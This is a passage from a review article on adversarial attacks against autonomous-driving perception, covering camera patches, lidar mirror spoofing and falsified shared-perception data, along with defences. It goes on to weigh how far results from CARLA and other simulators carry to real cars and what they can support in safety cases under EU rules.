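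The researchers first tested the models in an open loop on nuScenes, a set of recordings from real roads. They measured how far each planned path was from the human driver's. Under the strongest standard attack, the training reduced UniAD's average error from 2.55 to 1.78 metres, but it also raised its error without an attack from 1.08 to 1.28 metres. VAD's error fell by only 11 centimetres under the same attack and rose by 35 centimetres without one.

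They then tested both models in CARLA 0.9.15, using Leaderboard 2.0 routes in Towns 12 and 13 and some shorter routes. The attack added one precomputed noise pattern to every image, so it needed no optimisation during the drive. The success columns give the share of traffic situations of each type that the model handled correctly.

| Model and condition | Driving score | Merging | Overtaking | Emergency braking | Traffic signs |
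|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, no attack | 39.42 | 4.11% | 12.50% | 14.54% | 18.54% |
| UniAD, attacked | 37.91 | 1.25% | 6.67% | 7.27% | 17.64% |
| UniAD after training, attacked | 38.86 | 3.33% | 10.32% | 27.41% | 27.41% |
| VAD, no attack | 37.72 | 12.50% | 17.50% | 14.54% | 25.55% |
| VAD, attacked | 25.64 | 5.56% | 0% | 0% | 20.00% |
| VAD after training, attacked | 35.39 | 12.5% | 16.7% | 11.8% | 22.68% |

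The attack lowered UniAD's score by only 1.5 points, so there was little for the training to recover. This drop may be no larger than the normal variation between runs, which the table doesn't include. VAD lost 12 points and failed in every overtaking and emergency-braking situation. According to the table, the training brought VAD's score back up to 35.39, recovering most of the loss. But the paper's text gives the trained VAD's score as 26.87, which would mean the training recovered only about 1 point.

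The table also lacks results for the trained models without an attack. The nuScenes tests suggest that the training makes normal driving somewhat worse, which matters more in daily use than an attack that may never happen. Both models drove poorly to begin with, and neither succeeded in more than about a quarter of the situations of any type.

The CARLA attack was also a fairly easy test of the defence, because the attacker did not design the noise to get around it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried attacks designed with knowledge of MA²T on nuScenes. The training reduced UniAD's planning error under the strongest of these by 3.49 metres, or 58%, but left an error of about 2.5 metres, which is enough to put a car in the next lane.

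### Lidar attacks and combined sensors

Closed-loop attacks on lidar are rarer in CARLA than attacks on cameras. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) compare nine earlier studies of lidar and related attacks and list none that used CARLA for simulation. Their own attack needs only mirrors. A lidar calculates distance from the time a laser pulse takes to return, as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line. If a mirror 8 metres away deflects the pulse onto a wall 5 metres from the mirror, the lidar records a point 13 metres away in the direction of the mirror, where there may be nothing. A mirror tilted towards the sky sends the pulses away, so an obstacle behind it disappears from the scan.

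The researchers measured these effects outdoors with a commercial lidar and about $60 worth of mirrors. They then wrote software that reproduces the measured effects in CARLA by adding false points or removing real ones while a car drives. The phantom objects also caused false emergency braking on a real test vehicle that ran Autoware.

Comparing lidar with camera data, as many cars could do, doesn't automatically solve the problem. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes an attack on MVX-Net, a detector that uses both. The attacker adds false lidar points above a car so that the detector misses it. The evaluation counted missed detections in recordings from the KITTI dataset, so the result is component-level.

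Transfuser and Interfuser also combine cameras and lidar, so the study by Sahu and colleagues tests sensor fusion in closed loop, though it corrupts only the cameras. A fuller test would run the same routes with only the cameras corrupted, then only the lidar, then both. If the agent failed in both of the first two cases, adding a second sensor would have given an attacker another way to cause a failure.

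Another possible check is to compare a car's lidar scan with scans from its neighbours, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) do in *Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks*. The method assumes that an attacker can usually deceive only one car's lidar at a time, so the other scans will expose the false points. In a CARLA simulation, it correctly identified false obstacles, hidden obstacles and adversarial objects. However, it depends on honest neighbours, and a dishonest one can use the shared data for an attack.

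### False positions in shared data

Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested such an attack, using the false feature maps described earlier to shift a real vehicle's apparent position slightly in each frame. In a "move-in" attack, a vehicle in the next lane seems to drift into the victim's lane, so the victim brakes unnecessarily. In a "move-out" attack, a vehicle in the victim's path appears to be outside the lane, so the victim brakes too late or not at all.

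The attacker first calculates what a lidar would record if the vehicle were at the false position, and converts this into feature values. These values often have too little influence on the combined result, so the attacker multiplies them by about 2 or 3. A small neural network then makes final corrections.

The researchers first tested the attack on single frames of recorded data. In OPV2V, a dataset recorded in simulation, it moved the detected vehicle close to the chosen position in 75% to 94% of cases, depending on the victim's model. In V2X-Real, which contains recordings of real vehicles, the figure was 76%. They then attacked three frames in each of a set of traffic scenes and checked whether the victim's software predicted that the other vehicle would come within 3 metres, which they consider close enough to trigger emergency braking.

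| Dataset | Scenes | Scenes with a predicted distance below 3 metres |
|---|---|---|
| OPV2V (simulated) | 102 | 19% to 50% |
| V2X-Real (real vehicles) | 45 | 7% to 11% |

The ranges cover different victim models and different levels of attacker knowledge. The rate on real recordings is much lower, probably partly because the vehicles were farther apart even without an attack. The "up to 50%" in the paper's abstract therefore applies only to simulated scenes.

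For the closed-loop tests, the researchers used CARLA 0.9.16 and a modular pipeline with a tracker, a predictor and an adaptive cruise control. Only the victim and the attacker shared data, so there was no genuine data from a third car to contradict the false position. In the tests on recorded data, however, such data had weakened the attack only slightly.

The move-in attack made the victim brake on 9 of 12 clear roads. On average, the car lost 11.7 km/h, about half its speed, within a second. That deceleration, about 3.3 m/s², is close to what the planner in PASS treats as comfortable. But in the worst case, the car slowed from at least 22 km/h to 6.5 km/h, which a driver close behind would not expect.

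The move-out attack delayed braking in 4 of 10 cases in which a stopped vehicle partly blocked the lane. The time to collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5 seconds, and at least two runs ended in a collision, at 13.5 and 12.3 km/h. Results at these low speeds are weak evidence of how the attack would work on a fast road. With so few cases, the true success rates could be anywhere from about 43% to 95% for false braking and from 12% to 74% for delayed braking.

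Another reason the rate for false braking may be too high is that the attacker's program searched through several attempts for the best result, while a real attacker usually gets one attempt per encounter. Roads where the program had found false braking didn't always produce it again on a rerun.

In the failed attacks, the rest of the pipeline protected the victim car. In one run, the phantom lane change was so far ahead that the planner never treated the other vehicle as an obstacle, and the victim continued at 23.2 km/h. In another, the attacker altered only every second frame, so the blocking vehicle reappeared in its correct position between attacked frames and the victim stopped safely.

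The researchers also developed a defence called PoseGuard. Earlier defences often compare the cars' entire feature maps, which change little when one vehicle is shifted slightly. PoseGuard first selects the objects that could affect the victim's driving, then checks whether the shared result disagrees with what the victim's own sensors detect. If it does, PoseGuard compares the cars' feature values only around that object. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean cases, this final comparison detected 58% to 84% of the attacks in the OPV2V scenes and about half of those in V2X-Real. In CARLA, PoseGuard detected the attack in all 22 runs.

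PoseGuard works mainly because the attacker amplifies the false feature values. Without this amplification, the attack still moved the vehicle successfully in 42% to 68% of cases in the single-frame OPV2V tests, while PoseGuard detected only 9% to 15%. The researchers describe this weaker attack as unreliable, but an attacker who can try again at the next junction may not need it to be reliable. PoseGuard only raises an alarm, and the researchers leave the car's response to future work. The 22 detections therefore don't show that the car would have avoided the collisions.

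## How far simulated attack results carry to real roads

Most of the driving results so far come from virtual cars. A printed copy of a patch that stops a car in CARLA might also stop a real car, or it might do nothing. The reality gap can make an attack look more or less harmful in simulation than it would be on the road. The most direct way to measure the gap is to run the same test on a virtual and a physical car, but such tests are rare, especially for attacks.

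### One stop sign in SVL and on a real road

Shen and colleagues compared stop-sign detection on a real road and in simulation. They printed a ShapeShifter stop sign, mounted it over a portable sign on a dead-end road, and drove towards it 20 times at 10 mph from 300 feet (91 metres) away. A phone on the windscreen filmed each approach. They then repeated the drive once in SVL, the simulator behind PASS, on a road of similar shape. For each frame of the real and simulated drives, they recorded the detector's confidence that it had found a stop sign.

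For each real drive, the researchers calculated Pearson's correlation coefficient *r* between the real and simulated confidence values. An *r* of 1 means that the values plot as a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The coefficient averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80. The researchers count anything above 0.5 as strong and conclude that the simulator is realistic enough for evaluating attacks of this type. Their simulated attacks also had success rates similar to the originals. ShapeShifter succeeded at 12 of 15 combinations of distance and angle, compared with 11 of 15 in its inventors' tests, and RP2 succeeded in 66.4% of frames, compared with 63.5%.

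An *r* of 0.75 means the simulated values account for about 56% of the variation in the real ones (0.75²). Some of this agreement is probably unrelated to the attack, because a stop sign gets larger in the picture during any approach. Repeating the drives with a clean sign would have shown how much. All 20 correlations were statistically significant, but the roughly 400 frames in each drive are far from independent.

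The coefficient also ignores how high the values are. Suppose the simulated confidence is 0.2 at 40 metres, 0.4 at 30 metres, 0.6 at 20 metres and 0.8 at 10 metres, and the real confidence is always half as high. Then *r* is exactly 1, but with the detection threshold of 0.3 that ShapeShifter used, the detector finds the simulated sign from 30 metres and the real one only from 20 metres. A car that needs 26 metres to stop, as at 30 mph with gentle braking, would stop in time in the simulation but cross the stop line on a real road.

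Even a perfect match between SVL and the real road would not validate a crash rate in CARLA. CARLA renders images with a different engine, so the same detector may respond differently to the same patch. The cars in the comparison also drove past the sign at a steady speed, which did not test the planner, brakes or controller, and the dead-end road had no traffic to collide with. A tester would have to check each of these factors in CARLA before treating a simulated crash rate as a real one.

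### When simulators disagree

Results from one simulator often fail to carry over even to another simulator. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran three lane-keeping systems in the simulators BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity. On one 70-metre road with three bends, the same driving model left its lane in BeamNG and Donkey but not in Udacity. When they searched for failures in a single simulator, on average only 47% of the failures also occurred in the others. Searching with two simulators at once raised the share to 70%.

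These tests involved neither attacks nor CARLA, so the 47% can't be used as a correction factor for attack studies. But they suggest that it is worth repeating a successful attack in a second simulator. Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than a road test, since both simulators may leave out the same thing, such as dirt on the lens.

Combining simulators can also help to predict how a particular car will behave. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) reports that two general-purpose simulators together approximated the digital twin of a small physical car better than either did alone. A digital twin is a simulation that copies one particular vehicle or place as closely as possible. Since the twin is itself a simulation, the result doesn't show how the physical car would drive.

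### A small car, a full-size car and their digital twins

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a physical car with its simulated twin and included an attack in the comparison. Their car was a 1:16 scale model that drove at up to 5 km/h around an 11-metre indoor track. They reproduced the track in a simulator and matched the virtual camera's height, field of view and frame rate to the real camera's. Three lane-keeping models steered the car from its camera images.

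In ordinary laps, the steering angles on the two tracks were statistically indistinguishable, but the physical car followed a less smooth path. Comparing only the models' outputs would not have revealed this difference.

The researchers then added a precomputed noise pattern to the camera images to push the car left or right. They varied its strength and used it either throughout the lap or only near bends. For comparison, they also tried 19 ordinary image corruptions, such as blur, fog and changes of brightness, at five strengths. The table gives the number of settings in which the car left the track, even briefly:

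| Driving model | Attack, simulated | Attack, physical | Corruptions, simulated | Corruptions, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 57 of 95 | 66 of 95 |
| Chauffeur | 8 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 63 of 95 | 68 of 95 |
| Epoch | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 77 of 95 | 72 of 95 |
| Total | 32 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 197 of 285 | 206 of 285 |

The simulation overstated the effect of the attack and slightly understated the effect of ordinary corruptions. The difference for corruptions is larger if we count only the settings in which the car failed to return to the track. There were 152 of these in the simulation and 191 on the physical car. Stocco and colleagues suggest that real images are noisier than simulated ones, which makes driving harder but also disrupts the attacker's precisely calculated pattern.

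Chauffeur accounts for eight of the ten extra failures under attack, so the overall difference depends heavily on one model. Some of the difference may also come from the models rather than the surroundings, because the researchers trained one version of each model on simulated images and another on real ones, and the attacker computed the noise from the training images of the version under attack. Software added the noise after the camera had taken each picture, so the test doesn't show what happens to a printed pattern.

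No attack did more harm to the physical car than to the virtual one, and the researchers conclude that simulation alone is a reliable way to test attacks. The evidence for this is thin because the simulated car completed only four attacked laps without leaving the track. The physical car also completed those four, but with so few laps, it could still fail in about half of the cases where the simulated car succeeds.

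*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) compares simulation with a full-size car, though without an attack. On a closed test site, a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy crossed, hesitated and continued. The researchers had built a digital twin of the site in SVL and simulated 1,294 variations of this encounter. About 2% were unsafe, meaning that the car's centre came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's centre.

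They then tried seven variations on the track. The simulated car had failed in two of them, and in eight runs of those two, the real car failed five times, including one collision. In 15 runs of the five variations that the simulated car had passed, the real car failed once. If the simulated results had no bearing on the real ones and the runs were independent, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

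The simulator was much worse at predicting individual runs. In one variation, the smallest distance to the pedestrian was 4.8 metres in the simulation but ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres in five runs on the track. In another, the simulated car stayed at least 5.9 metres away, while the real car came within 1.9 metres in one run. Track tests are also slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half-day for about 25 runs.

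### Where the gap comes from

Neither comparison measured how much each difference between simulation and road contributed to the error in simulated results. For most of these differences, the direction of the error must be inferred from indirect evidence, and for some it is unknown.

CARLA's lighting can make an attack look weaker or stronger than it is. In daytime scenes, it bleached the patches Wong and colleagues were testing. They then used an unlit patch, which probably favoured the attacker. In the model-car tests, changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation made the simulated car leave the track in 27 of 45 settings and the physical car in 38 of 45. An attack test under constant simulated light may therefore miss failures that changing light would cause on the road, with or without a patch.

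A rendered pattern probably works better than a printed patch would, because a printer can't reproduce every colour and the sheet may wrinkle or get dirty. Patterns can also become less effective when moved from print to simulation. When the Intel group transferred its printed T-shirt pattern to CARLA, the pattern worked only from a limited set of camera positions. A pattern seems to work best in the environment for which the attacker optimised it, so patches optimised on CARLA images are the most likely to lose effectiveness when printed.

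Real cameras add noise and motion blur, and adjust their exposure as the light changes. These effects should weaken a finely tuned pattern, as Stocco and colleagues suspect happened in their tests. But glare or blur can also make a clean sign harder to detect, which makes it easier for a patch attack to succeed. Simulated results therefore probably overstate how well attacks that depend on exact pixel values work on real roads. For large, coarse patches, it is unknown whether simulation overstates or understates the effect.

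The Apollo researchers list the lower density of simulated lidar points as a possible cause of their discrepancies, but they did not test it separately. With fewer points on an object, an attacker has fewer to remove, so the simulation would overstate how well a hiding attack works. But the detector may also miss the object even without an attack. Simulated lidar attacks are most credible when they are based on measurements from a real lidar, as the mirror attack described earlier was.

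A simulation understates an attack's effect when the simulated car's tyres and brakes stop it faster than the real car's would, and overstates it when they stop it more slowly. Suppose the simulated car brakes at 6 m/s² and the real one, on a wet road, brakes at only 4 m/s². From 30 mph, the real car needs about 22 metres to stop instead of 15. If a patch hides the stop sign until the car is 20 metres away, the simulated car stops with 5 metres to spare, while the real one crosses the line at about 10 mph. The 2023 stop-sign tests with gentler braking suggest that the effect can be large.

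The simulator's settings can also introduce errors of this kind. *SimFusion* (2026) tested Autoware in CARLA with a time step of 0.15 seconds and otherwise default settings. If the default limit of ten substeps applied, each substep lasted 0.015 seconds, which is too long for CARLA to compute vehicle speeds accurately.

A synchronous run pauses while the agent and the attacker compute, so its results leave out computing delay. They therefore usually understate the effect of hiding attacks that use a printed patch, but overstate the effect of attacks that the attacker would have to compute during the drive.

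A human driver might notice that a car is about to run a stop sign and brake, preventing a collision that occurs in the simulation. Another might be looking at a phone and hit a car that has stopped for a phantom sign. It is not known whether simulations generally overstate or understate collisions as a result. *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios* (2024) compares how people behave around an automated vehicle in reality and in a virtual copy of the same place, and warns that the gap grows when several road users interact. Also, if a script sends a car across the junction at the wrong moment in every run, the collision rate measures the danger at that moment, not how often the attack would cause a crash in ordinary traffic.

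### Published attacks on commercial cars

The driving software is another major difference, since CARLA studies usually attack open-source agents rather than the secret models in commercial cars. To find out how much this matters, Wang and colleagues tested published hiding attacks on the sign recognition of four 2023 and 2024 cars from bestselling brands in the US.

The researchers chose three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that had already worked in the physical world on research models they had not been optimised against. They optimised each attack against two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and printed the patterns as stickers for stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. The researchers tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph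 on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons.

All the cars recognised the clean signs every time. Only two of the 30 combinations hid a sign. RP2 optimised on Faster R-CNN and SIB optimised on YOLOv5 both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. The overall success rate of 6.7% is far below the 51.6% average that the attacks' inventors reported for unfamiliar research models.

The drop from 51.6% to 6.7% shows that success against research models is a poor predictor of success against commercial ones. It doesn't measure the reality gap, because the original tests also used physical signs. The ranking of the attacks changed too. FTE had the highest reported rate, 89.8%, but failed on all four cars, while RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, and produced one of the two reliable successes.

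Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' long memory for signs may be a major reason for the failures. It can't be the only reason, because all six attacks on stop-sign recognition failed against the car without such a memory, and both successful attacks were on a car with one. Differences between the public detectors and the cars' own models are probably at least as important.

The low speed may have made the attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph, so its camera has many more chances to detect the sign at the lower speed. Three runs per combination are also too few to rule out attacks that work occasionally. The researchers estimate that their findings apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but this figure includes all sales of five brands, one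 of which they did not test.

The test also measured the car's display rather than its driving. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. A person was driving, so a missing symbol is not a stop-line violation. The study didn't include driverless taxis, which may also have lidar and detailed maps.

### Connecting CARLA to physical vehicles

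Some researchers are trying to narrow the gap between simulated and real-world results by replacing parts of the simulation with real equipment. *MetAdv* describes a platform that links CARLA 0.9.15 to physical vehicles through three layers. The top layer lets the tester choose an attack and an evaluation method. The middle layer runs the simulated scene and its sensors, and the bottom layer sends the simulator's control commands to a vehicle in a matching physical setting. A tester can start with software alone, then add physical hardware, and finally test a whole vehicle.

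The platform includes 23 attacks on digital images and 10 that alter the appearance of objects. Its designers list Apollo and openpilot among the supported driving systems, and the Tesla Model 3 and Xiaomi SU7 among the supported cars. The platform can also record a driver's eye movements and brain activity, and count how often the driver takes over during an attack.

MetAdv's published description explains what the platform can do but doesn't compare measured results from simulation and physical tests. It therefore doesn't show that an attack that succeeds in the CARLA layer also succeeds on the vehicle. Even if it did, a test that still takes its images from CARLA would include real tyres, brakes and delays, but not a real camera or a printed patch.

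### Rebuilding real streets inside CARLA

Other researchers are trying to make simulated images more realistic, mainly with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs in three-dimensional space. A program adjusts the blobs' positions, shapes and colours until they reproduce a set of real photographs. It can then render the scene from new camera positions, usually with much more realistic detail than a game engine.

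*Cam2Sim* (2026) presents a tool that turns recordings from a real car into CARLA scenarios with such images. The tool can replay the recorded drive or let a driving agent steer in closed loop. Its designers validated it with a research vehicle and published the recording and the scripts for repeating the evaluation. They leave larger tests and the reconstruction of moving objects and roadside elements to future work. The missing reconstruction is a serious limitation for attack research, because attackers typically alter signs, billboards and clothes.

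In *CARLA-GS* (2026), CARLA calculates how the vehicles move along a planned path, and a Gaussian renderer produces the images. The method is meant for creating rare and dangerous situations. The paper reports that images from viewpoints outside the original recording can contain tears, especially in nearby vehicles, so the method replaces those vehicles with separately reconstructed models.

Such tears could spoil a test of a steering attack. If the patch works, the car leaves the recorded route and its camera reaches those unfamiliar viewpoints. The agent may then make a mistake because of a torn image, and the tester may attribute the mistake to the patch. A reconstructed scene also keeps the lighting from the original recording, so a patch added later won't automatically have the right shadows and glare.

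CARLA's documentation, which *Instant NuRec* (2026) cites, describes a connection to NVIDIA's reconstruction software, NuRec. The connection makes realistic images easier to use, but it doesn't show that a detector responds to a patch in a reconstructed street as it would on the real one. To test that, researchers could film a patched sign from a moving car, reconstruct the street, and compare the detector's output on real and reconstructed frames from the same positions. They could then repeat the test with a car that brakes for the sign.

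### Comparing attacks and predicting crashes

Besides reporting their correlation result, Shen and colleagues defend simulation by arguing that simulators are still improving and that a practical attack should be able to cope with a simulator as just another environment. The second argument is a good reason to distrust an attack that works only on one stretch of road. However, an attack that works on real roads could still fail in CARLA because of the simulator's rendering, and a tester would wrongly dismiss it.

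A simulator can compare attacks correctly even if some of its numbers are wrong. For example, if it makes all attacks look 20% too strong, their order stays the same. The model-car tests offer some support for this. The three driving models ranked in the same order by number of failures under ordinary corruptions in the simulation and on the physical track. Chauffeur was also the most resistant to the attack in both.

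But the order of the disturbances by harm changed. For DAVE-2 and Chauffeur, weather did the most harm in the simulator, while changes in brightness, contrast and saturation did the most harm on the physical car. Present simulators are therefore probably good enough to compare two similar patches on the same agent, or the same agent with and without a defence. A comparison between a patch and a blur attack is less trustworthy, because the gap between simulation and reality may affect them differently.

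Predicting outcomes is much harder, because the errors no longer cancel out. To turn a 30% violation rate in CARLA into a rate for real junctions, a researcher would need to know how the printed patch looks to the car's camera, how the commercial software responds to it and how well the car brakes. Predicting crashes would also require knowing how the surrounding traffic behaves. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, list the effect of simulation fidelity on safety claims among the field's unresolved questions. They give an example of formal reasoning about how well simulated and real results match, which they describe as a first step.

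## What a simulated attack test can support in a safety case

A manufacturer can't show that a vehicle is safe with a single test, so it combines many results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case in similar terms and presents it as the core of the new United Nations rules on automated driving. The main claim might be that a driverless shuttle is acceptably safe on one route in daylight. That claim depends on many smaller claims about the brakes, the sensors, the software and the people who maintain them. An attack test in CARLA can support some of the smaller claims, but it can't support the main claim on its own.

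### Four claims, from weak to strong

| Claim | What it needs | Is CARLA enough? |
|---|---|---|
| This agent can fail in this simulated scenario | Repeated attacked runs, benign runs and runs with a random patch | Yes |
| This defence helps against these attacks | The same attacks with and without the defence, plus benign runs that count needless stops | Yes, for the simulated car |
| This agent resists this class of attack | A definition of the class, and attackers who know the defence or an argument that covers every attack in the class | Rarely |
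| This vehicle is safe on the road | Evidence on all serious hazards, physical tests, an estimate of how often attacks occur, and data from vehicles in service | No |

Simulated results can be enough to support a claim about the specific attacks tested, but usually not a claim about a whole class of attack, such as any printed patch of up to 4 m² that someone can place beside the road. That class contains more patterns than anyone could test, so a list of patches that failed as attacks doesn't cover it.

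The claim that no attack in a class will succeed becomes more credible if skilled attackers fail despite having full knowledge of the agent and enough time to break it. Another attacker may still succeed. Reasoning about the agent's design can sometimes cover the whole class. For example, Wong and colleagues concluded that GPS rules alone block steering attacks on TCP at some locations. This conclusion requires correct position and route data, but it doesn't depend on which patches they tried.

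Most of the evidence for the safety claim about the whole vehicle is unrelated to attacks, since a car that resists every known adversarial patch may still be unsafe for other reasons, such as bad brakes.

### Why a failure shows more than a pass

The argument from a failed run to a weakness has three premises:

1. The car broke a rule or crashed in repeated runs with the patch.
2. It did not do so in otherwise identical runs with the clean object or a random patch.
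3. There were enough runs to make chance an unlikely explanation.

It follows that the patch caused the failures and that the agent has a weakness in the tested set-up. That weakness disproves the claim that the agent always copes with the scenario, however many other tests it has passed. It doesn't prove that a real car has the same weakness. In the model-car tests by Stocco and colleagues, 10 of the 36 attack settings made the simulated car leave the track but not the physical model car.

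The argument from a series of passes to resistance needs a different set of premises:

1. The tester tried certain attacks in certain places and settings.
2. The car did not fail in any of them.
3. No other attack, place or setting within an attacker's reach would have a worse effect.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, for which the test provides very little evidence. That premise did not hold in Wang and colleagues' stop-sign study, where redesigning one attack raised its violation rate at 35 mph from zero to 100%. Without the third premise, the passing results apply only to the attacks, places and settings tried, and even there a small number of runs can miss occasional failures.

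A pass is more informative if the tester has shown that the attack works when the defence is off. Otherwise, the car may have passed because the patch was badly made or the insertion code had a bug. Knowing why the car passed also helps. If the logs show that the detector found the sign 30 metres away in every run, the tester knows how much margin the car had and what a better attack would have to change.

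### Attackers who choose the place and the pattern

Suppose a tester tries one patch in 1,000 combinations of junction, light and traffic, and the car runs the stop sign in 20 of them, an average violation rate of 2%. For ordinary hazards such as fog, this average is useful if the sample resembles the conditions the car will meet, because fog isn't more common at the junctions where a detector is weak.

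An attacker can look for those junctions. Someone with a copy of the agent could repeat the 1,000 tests, find the 20 combinations that work and put the patch at one of those junctions at the right time of day. The violation rate there could be close to 100%. If *p*(*a*, *s*) is the probability that attack *a* causes a violation in scenario *s*, the tester has measured

average over *s* of *p*(*a*, *s*), for one fixed *a*

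while the attacker is looking for

maximum over *a* and *s* of *p*(*a*, *s*)

An attack with a low average success rate across scenarios can still have a high success rate in a particular scenario. For example, an attack that always works in one of 1,000 equally weighted scenarios and never works in the others has an average success rate of 0.1%.

Real attackers will usually do worse than the maximum because they can't control the traffic and their copy of the agent may be out of date. If half of the chosen combinations work on the real street, the violation rate is still 50%, 25 times the tester's average.

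An adaptive attacker also changes the pattern after learning about a defence. PoseGuard, the defence for shared perception data, missed most attacks once the attacker left out the amplification that the defence relies on. The weaker attack succeeded less often, but a safety case that reported only the detection rates for the standard attack would still mislead its readers. Testers should therefore let the attacker optimise against the defended agent, and report results for the worst location as well as the average.

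### From a crash rate to a risk

A crash rate under attack tells us what happens once a car meets an attack. To estimate a risk, we also need to know how often cars meet one:

deaths per hour = attacks met per hour × probability of a crash per attack × probability of a death per crash

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. For comparison, a footnote in it suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, as an indicative limit for entering the market. Manufacturers may justify other measures.

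Suppose an attack causes a crash in 30% of CARLA runs, the crash rate is the same on the road, and one in 100 of these crashes kills someone. The probability that an attack kills someone is then 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.003.

| A car meets an attack once in | Deaths per hour | Compared with 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 30 times as high |
| 30,000 hours | 10⁻⁷ | The same |
| 1,000,000 hours | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 3% |

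The 30% crash rate could therefore reflect either a very serious risk or a small one. The limit also covers deaths from all causes, so only part of it can be allotted to deaths from attacks.

No reliable public figure seems to exist for how often attacks occur. In 2021, Dede, Naydenov and colleagues wrote in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, a report for two EU bodies, that knowledge of the field was limited to theory and to experiments in laboratories and controlled settings. They thought wider use of automated vehicles could change this quickly.

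Past frequency would be a poor guide to future attacks anyway, because attackers react to opportunities. If someone publishes an adversarial patch that works on a popular car, the rate may jump within days. Attacks on a fleet also come in clusters. At the middle rate in the table, a fleet of a thousand cars, each driving 10 hours a day, would meet an attack about every three days. But if the cars all run the same software, a single adversarial patch on a busy street could affect many of them on the same morning. A safety case can address this by showing the risk for several assumed frequencies and stating how quickly the operator would notice an attack and reroute or stop the cars.

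### What simulation can still contribute

No test covers every attack, and a track test covers far fewer than CARLA does, so requiring full coverage could be seen as an impossible standard. This is a good reason to use simulation to compare designs, find failures cheaply and decide what to test on a track, all of which it does well.

A developer choosing between two trackers can run both against the same attacks on the same routes and pick the one that does much better across many settings. The developer can also disable one component at a time to find which one prevents crashes, then focus on making it reliable.

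The full-size Apollo tests show how simulation can help a team choose which track tests to run. The real car failed much more often in the variations that the simulated car had failed than in those it had passed. An attack team with time for only a few track runs should therefore probably use most of them on variations that failed in simulation. It should also test some that passed, because otherwise it will miss attacks that work on the real car but not in the simulator.

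A simulated failure belongs in a safety case even if nobody has reproduced it on a track. It identifies a hazard that the manufacturer has to deal with by changing the design, testing a real car or explaining why the failure can't happen on the road.

### Turning one CARLA result into a limited claim

Wong and colleagues' steering tests make a good example. TCP stayed in its lane when they placed steering patches at two locations in Town 2. A developer might be tempted to write in a safety case: "GPS rules protect the vehicle from adversarial patches." Each part of this sentence needs a limit:

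- "GPS rules" is justified, because the car left its lane when the researchers disabled the rules.
- "Protect" should become "kept the car in its lane", because the same rules didn't prevent other patches from stopping the car.
- "The vehicle" was the TCP agent in CARLA, with correct target points from the simulator.
- "Adversarial patches" were steering patches that the researchers had optimised against TCP's model without trying to get around its rules.

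The limited claim would read:

In CARLA's Town 2, TCP's GPS rules kept the car in its lane at Road #5 and Turn #2 despite steering patches optimised against TCP's model but not against the rules. The simulator supplied correct target points.

This claim can support a larger argument that a route check limits steering errors. The natural next tests would add patches designed to get around the rules and a realistic error in the car's position. If the car still stays in its lane, the developer can widen the claim to include those conditions. Extending it to a real vehicle would require testing a printed patch on a test track.

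### What the EU rules require

Regulation 2022/1426 allows manufacturers to use simulation, particularly for scenarios that are difficult to test on a track or in traffic. They must show what the simulation tool covers, that it is valid for the scenario concerned, and how its results correlate with physical tests. For a patched stop sign, the manufacturer would therefore need evidence that the detector responds to the simulated patch as it does to a printed one, as well as a good match on ordinary braking tests. The stop-sign comparison in SVL showed that correlation can be high even when there is an error in the distance at which the detector finds the sign.

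Approval under the regulation "may not be based solely on computer simulations". The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests relevant to the vehicle's use. In one test, a pedestrian dummy crosses the lane at 5 km/h. Another checks that the vehicle doesn't brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it could safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. An attack tester could add a patterned shirt to the first test and a printed patch to the second, but the regulation doesn't require either.

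Several of its provisions on performance and on the manufacturer's safety concept cover related risks, though none mentions adversarial patches or perception attacks. The manufacturer's analysis must cover situations in which the system misunderstands its surroundings, "intentional tampering" with the system, and cybersecurity threats. The perception system must also be robust against faulty sensor data. The European Commission refers to UN Regulation No. 155 on vehicle cybersecurity for protection from unauthorised access.

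A sticker on a stop sign doesn't fit neatly into these categories, because the attacker tampers with the sign, not the driving system, and gains no unauthorised access to the car. It probably belongs under misunderstood surroundings, since a car that misses a stop sign is dangerous whatever the cause, but a manufacturer could interpret the rules narrowly and leave it out. UN Regulation No. 155 comes closer to naming some of the attacks in this field. Its list of example threats includes a Sybil attack, in which false messages make it appear that nonexistent vehicles are on the road, and the use of a magnet to mislead a gearbox sensor.

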